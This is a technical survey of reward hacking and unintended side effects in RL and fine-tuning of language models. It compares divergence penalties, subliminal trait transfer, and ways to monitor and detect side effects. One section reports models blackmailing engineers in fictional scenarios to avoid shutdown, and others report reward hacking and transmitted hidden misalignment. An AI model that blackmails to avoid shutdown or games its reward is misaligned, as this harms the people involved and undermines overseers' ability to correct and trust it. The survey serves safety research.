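KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If a behaviour's probability rises from 50 to 90 percent, chi-squared is 0.64. If it rises from 1 to 90 percent, chi-squared is 80. If it rises from one in a billion to 90 percent, chi-squared is about 810 million, while KL divergence is only 18.3 nats.

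A chi-squared penalty also blocks the exploit described by Kwa and colleagues, which relies on very rare, overrated answers. In the earlier example, the KL divergence is below 0.01 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000.

Like KL divergence, chi-squared divergence only slightly penalizes harms that become more common but stay rare. Raising the frequency of a harm from 0.1 to 1 percent adds only 0.08 to the divergence, compared with 97 for raising an intended behaviour from 1 to 99 percent.

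The case for chi-squared rests on a theorem. Measure the improvement in each reward over the reference policy in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. Then

$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The standardized proxy equals r times the standardized true reward plus an error, whose standard deviation under the reference policy is √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the error's average by at most that standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this worst case from the proxy improvement and dividing by r gives the bound.

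With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1.5 and a chi-squared of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the chi-squared is 9 instead, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement. The developer also needs some information about the true reward to estimate r. The theorem does not cover policies that do anything the reference policy never does.

### KL and chi-squared compared

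Occupancy measures have no simple formula in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio. They use this estimate to calculate a penalty, which they subtract from the reward. They alternate between training the network and training the policy.

They compared the penalties in four simulated environments and in RL on a language model, where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

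| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| **No penalty** | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| **KL, actions** | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| **Chi-squared, actions** | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| **KL, states** | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
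| **Chi-squared, states** | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| **KL, states and actions** | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| **Chi-squared, states and actions** | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| **Trained on the true reward** | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic environments, the action penalties kept the policy about as good as the reference, while the occupancy penalties improved on it. Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy generally mattered more than switching the divergence from KL to chi-squared.

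These results use each method's best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer would be less likely to choose a poor one.

The language-model column has no occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are the same in a single-turn conversation, where the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The penalties differ once the model takes several turns or uses tools.

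An occupancy penalty is still a broad constraint because it covers all the states the agent visits, so it can hinder learning a new task just as a KL penalty does. If the reference policy never cooks, learning to make an omelette requires visiting states that the penalty discourages. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe this as a tension between suppressing reward hacking and permitting real improvement. Their method has no fixed reference policy. It rejects a new experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that scores lower under the agent's current value estimate. The method worked in seven simulated environments but needed initial data free of reward hacking.

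The penalty's accuracy also depends on the network that estimates it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) analyses how many samples such a network needs, assuming it can represent the true probability ratio. If the state leaves out part of the world, the penalty misses any damage there.

### Language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states. An agent with access to email and the web can observe very little of what its actions change. To measure its impact, it would also need to predict what would have happened without those actions.

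Work on language-model agents has therefore concentrated on measuring side effects. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on text versions of the classic safety gridworlds. In the level where the agent can push a box into a corner, the models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden reward, which includes safety, than on the reward they could observe. In other levels, training smaller models with RL widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. Larger models, different prompts, finer credit for individual steps and more exploration didn't fix this, but they didn't report trying an impact penalty.

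Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did adapt AUP to language models, though only for choosing actions after training. Their program picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|,$$

where U is the main model's own score for the action, each q_i is the score of an overseer model and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, λ rises if the action caused a violation and otherwise falls slightly, much like a Lagrange multiplier. The developer sets a target violation rate instead of λ.

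They tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the safest action** | 0% | 35.0 |
| **Target of 5 percent** | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| **Target of 10 percent** | 10.9% | 49.0 |
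| **Target of 15 percent** | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| **No penalty** | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, and the loosest target cut violations by about 40 percent with no loss of reward. A second test, on software tasks, also came close to its targets. However, the controller needs feedback after each action on whether that action caused a violation, and the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The five overseers also covered concerns the researchers had listed, so this version loses some of the breadth of random auxiliary goals.

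Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' side effects at evaluation time. They instead addressed them during training. They labelled each tool in a simulated office by its effect, such as reading data, making a correctable change or doing something irreversible, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to ask the user before any irreversible action. This narrow constraint on kinds of action needs no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The models learned the habit for the tools they had trained on, but lost much of it with unfamiliar tools. They had apparently linked it to the tools' names, and adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

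## Finding side effects that no constraint covers

A narrow constraint protects only behaviour that somebody thought of before training. To find other side effects, a developer has to notice a change and then show that the fine-tuning caused it. Both are hard because scores also vary between training runs, and a test may measure the form of an answer instead of its content.

### A change of style that affected what users were told

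In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a shorter, plainer style. Before training, 97.3 percent of the model's answers to 637 test prompts contained bullet points, and the median answer had at least 1,329 characters. Training on 519 rewritten answers reduced these figures to 0.6 percent and 152 characters.

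Han then measured two behaviours that the training did not target, and both had changed. The first was admitting ignorance, measured with questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. These questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The second was volunteering warnings when giving guidance about securities, for example that investors may lose their principal and that deposit insurance does not apply.

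The original model answered 18.59 percent of 8,139 unanswerable questions. To find out whether the new style or fine-tuning in general had changed this rate, Han repeated the training with the same prompts and settings but different answers. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Answers used for training | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewritten in the short style** | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
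| **The original model's own long answers** | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| **Long answers cut to the short length** | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| **Short answers that keep doubts and questions** | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The first two rows differ by 2.34 points, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.60. Comparing only with the original model would have shown an effect about a third as large, and two of the three style runs would have been statistically indistinguishable from no change.

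The other two rows were meant to show which property of the style mattered, but they don't. Cutting the long answers also reduced the share of expressions of doubt from 51.5 to 23.5 percent, and the model trained on the resulting data still wrote answers of about 1,300 characters. The runs in the last row differ too much from one another to support any conclusion.

A developer who monitored the usual bias statistic would have missed the change. Let A be the share of questions the model answers and L the share of those answers that are stereotyped. The user sees stereotyped answers at a rate of S = AL, and the change in that rate is exactly

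$$\Delta S=L_0\,\Delta A+A_1\,\Delta L,$$

where 0 marks the original model and 1 the trained one. In one comparison S rose from 16.02 to 17.16 percent, while L went only from 86.19 to 86.23 percent. Almost the whole increase came from answering more often, so a moment constraint on L would have registered nothing. Han warns against concluding that the model's preferences stayed the same, because the two values of L come from different sets of answered questions.

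Financial warnings fell much more. A strict detector found the required warnings in 27.6 percent of cases before the style training and 6.1 percent after it. A looser detector found them in 36.4 percent before and 14.0 percent after, so the rate fell by about 22 points with either detector.

Response length can account for most of this. Han told both models to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap between them shrank to 3 to 5 points at the two longer lengths and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. Asking the original model for short answers therefore removes most of the warnings too, although this doesn't prove that the training worked through length. Short answers can still contain warnings. After the model was trained further on 1,076 answers that included them, the strict detector found warnings in 94.5 percent of cases, and the model's median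 answer to the general prompts was 204 characters.

The exact figures for disclosure are somewhat uncertain because nobody has checked the detectors against human judgment, and the detectors agree less on some models than on others. When the looser detector found a warning, the strict one confirmed it 67.5 percent of the time for the original model but only 43.8 percent for the style-trained one. Han also could not confirm afterwards that each batch of disclosure answers came from the intended model. The study covers one model, one language and one main bias test.

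Even so, it shows why a list of constraints is hard to write in advance. The developer of a writing style would have had to guess that removing bullet points and shortening answers would also remove warnings about losing money. A constraint on answer length would have protected the warnings, but shorter answers were the intended change. A stranger side effect of later safety training was that fragments of simplified Chinese appeared in the Korean text, and the share of answers containing non-Korean script rose from 4.87 to 20.72 percent. A developer could easily constrain either of these changes after seeing it.

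### Subliminal learning

Han's training answers at least looked different from the model's usual ones, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known example, by Cloud and colleagues, a model that names owls as its favourite animal writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also starts to name owls as its favourite. Researchers have shown this reliably only when both models start from the same weights.

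In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested KL anchoring as a remedy. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write number sequences or solutions to school maths problems. They removed every example that mentioned the animal, then trained a student model on the rest with a forward KL penalty computed only on the training answers.

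The penalty's weight β is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The team calls this liminal training. They measured the trait as the model's probability of naming the animal in reply to 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", averaged over the whole training run. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

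| Training | Trait, from numbers | Trait, from maths | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral teacher** | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| **Biased teacher, no penalty** | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| **Biased teacher, liminal training** | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the trait and reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but the results varied between models. In Gemma-3-4B the trait still rose by 4.14 points, compared with 13.32 without the penalty. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain in maths.

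A second experiment showed that timing matters. It tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student would start answering English questions in French when its teacher solved maths problems in French.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| **Never** | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| **First pass only** | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| **First pass, then fading** | 5.5% | 51.8% |
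| **Throughout** | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| **Last pass only** | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only at the start gave nearly all the protection and kept most of the new skill. In the bad-medical-advice experiment, by contrast, misalignment appeared after researchers removed the penalty and kept training. Three passes may be too few to tell whether the French would have returned. The figures are also averages over the run, so they would only partly reflect a late rise.

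Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment in this way but could not do so reliably, so their results don't show whether the penalty would stop a dangerous trait. They did not test broadly for other side effects.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) transmitted misalignment from one model to another in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful answers to make a teacher, had it answer ordinary questions, and used another model to filter out any answer that looked misaligned. A student trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers to 57.6 percent of test prompts, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model.

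Better filtering would not always solve the problem. The student's rate still rose to 21.8 percent when it learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on a maths benchmark's reference solutions, none of which the teacher had written. The rate reached 67.2 percent in a third version, in which the student wrote its own answers and training minimized the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. That loss has the same form as the KL penalty in RL, with a misaligned teacher as the reference model. A KL penalty could therefore pass a hidden fault from the reference model to a model that started without it.

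### Training on cases that resemble the test

The obvious response to finding a side effect is to train against it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model with honeypots, which are scenarios that offer it an unethical way to reach its goal. One kind offered blackmail, another sabotaging research, and the third framing someone for a crime.

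| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Similar scenarios, model declines** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Similar scenarios, model declines and reasons about ethics** | About 30 million | 3% |
| **More of the same** | 85 million | About 1% |
| **Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets do equally well on this test. In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, however, the model trained to give advice did best, and training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such scenarios.

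Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies of a test is risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without reducing misalignment much. Narrow constraints carry the same risk, because a constraint's own statistic shows only whether training satisfied the constraint, and the behaviour behind it may still be unsafe. Examples about capital cities did little to prevent sycophancy about divisors, and the penalty on 20 internal features stayed near zero while misalignment came back.

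A developer needs at least one test that affects neither the training nor the choice of settings. If the developer tries ten values of β and keeps the one with the best audit score, the audit is no longer fully independent. Even an independent audit tests only some situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in others.

### KL divergence as an alarm

Measuring KL divergence can help developers detect side effects even when they don't penalize the divergence in training. They hold out a sample of general prompts and record how far the model diverges from the reference model on them as training proceeds. This doesn't require a list of behaviours to check, and it doesn't restrict the intended change.

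A low KL reading is reassuring because Pinsker's inequality limits how much any behaviour can have changed on those prompts. *TMS* (2026) applies the same inequality to average test scores. A high reading is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what changed or whether anyone would mind. Han's model would presumably have given a high reading on nearly every prompt, even if it had kept all the financial warnings, because its answers had become almost nine times shorter.

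The reading also depends on where in the answer the developer measures it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an alarm that compared one token per prompt, on 256 opening messages from real conversations. The original model opened a block of private reasoning there with a probability of 0.999, so a fine-tuned model that did the same would give a low reading whatever it wrote next. The researchers also had each model write full replies to 16 ordinary prompts. The original model answered 15 normally, but models after supervised fine-tuning answered between none and nine. Most often they finished their reasoning and then stopped without replying, a fault that a one-token measurement could easily miss.

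A single average can hide a large change on a few prompts, so it helps to measure the change on each kind of prompt separately. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) did this for ethical questions, toxic prompts and questions that a model should decline to answer. Training models to reason moved them much further from their starting points than ordinary instruction training did, and supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest. Separate measurements still can't detect changes on kinds of prompts that are missing from the sample.

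Work on emergent misalignment suggests sampling a range of tasks as well as topics. Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful answers in three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, and was usually worst on the task used in training. A sample that covers many topics but only requests for advice could therefore be misleading about the other tasks.

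### What control runs can attribute

An alarm shows that the model has changed, and control runs help find the cause. The best control is a second fine-tuning run that differs in one factor, because fine-tuning changes many behaviours at random. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the probability of naming an animal fluctuated even when the teacher had no favourite, and that it fluctuated most for animals the model already named often (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in their two settings). A developer who compared the trained model only with the original could mistake this fluctuation for an effect of the data.

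Control runs also have limits. They can explain a change only in behaviour that somebody measures, and the comparison doesn't reveal a side effect that occurs in both runs. Changing only one factor in a text is difficult too. When Han shortened the answers, the edit also removed their expressions of doubt. With only three runs on each side, the test Han used to compare whole runs can't give a p-value below 0.10, however clearly the two groups separate.

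### Forecasting side effects

Some methods try to predict side effects before anyone changes the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on steering a model's internal signals. The researchers steered each of three models, two Gemma and one Qwen, towards about 50 behaviours. Another model then scored the answers for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, refusal and initiative.

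Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Han's style training pushed a model strongly towards terseness, so it may have caused a similar group of changes, but nobody has tested whether the steering results hold for that kind of fine-tuning.

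The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in their effects, though developers often check it on the assumption that similar directions have similar effects. One reason is that effects need not be mutual. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Two directions have only one similarity score, so the score can't predict both of these opposite effects.

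Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j as

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

Here v_i is the steering direction, the matrix W estimates how a change at one layer carries through to a later one, and the direction r_j indicates how strongly behaviour j is present at that later layer. Learning W and r_j took at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, whereas measuring all the effects directly took about 128,000.

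For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time. The forecasts were weaker at ranking behaviours by size and direction of effect, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. A developer could use them to decide what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing. They cover only behaviours that are on the list and that the model's internal signals reveal reliably.

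Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning the model, they averaged its internal signals over the training data, then added this average to its signals while it answered test questions. The data contained hidden preferences that neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o could detect. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

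| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandas** | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| **The UK** | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| **Ronald Reagan** | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| **New York City** | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close. The third was in the right direction but far too small, and the fourth was in the wrong direction. The researchers also chose the signal strength that gave the best result, so forecasts made without knowing the outcome might be worse. The method also covers only the questions a developer thinks to test, so a developer who never asks about favourite leaders gets no warning about Reagan.

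### Searching for differences in the answers

Another approach is to look for any consistent difference between the two models' answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes one way to do this. Both models answer the same groups of related prompts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes a description of how they might differ. A second language model then scores how well new answers fit that description, without being told which model wrote them. The program keeps the description only if the scores separate the two models after a statistical correction for testing many descriptions. Each description costs about nine cents.

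The researchers applied this to a Llama model after editing ten facts in its weights. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about entertainers. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so that edit may have caused the drift. Nobody would have thought to write a constraint against it. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

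The search finds only the differences that its prompts bring out. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the search confirmed none of 135 proposed differences on prompts about personality. On prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, it confirmed about 10 of 50, including blanks and wrong facts. The researchers warn that the search can miss rare failures because it samples typical answers.

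Other comparisons have also found unplanned changes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a search through a model with emergent misalignment found both the harmful advice and a shift to much shorter answers. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that models trained to have one hidden quirk also invented facts and wandered off topic, and cautions that subtler changes may remain. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' token scores instead of their finished answers, but it describes the same difficulty, which is that if a change appears only in certain contexts, somebody has to find those contexts.

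For behaviour that a developer can name, monitoring internal signals during training is more sensitive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits, including power-seeking. Given two unseen checkpoints, one misaligned and one normal, the monitor ranked the misaligned one as more suspicious about 99 percent of the time. Rewording the prompts that define the traits hardly changed this accuracy, but the alarm threshold may need resetting. The monitor can still miss misbehaviour that doesn't involve those traits. Penalizing the directions for these seven traits during training would make the monitor less reliable, as happened with BLOCK-EM's 20 features.
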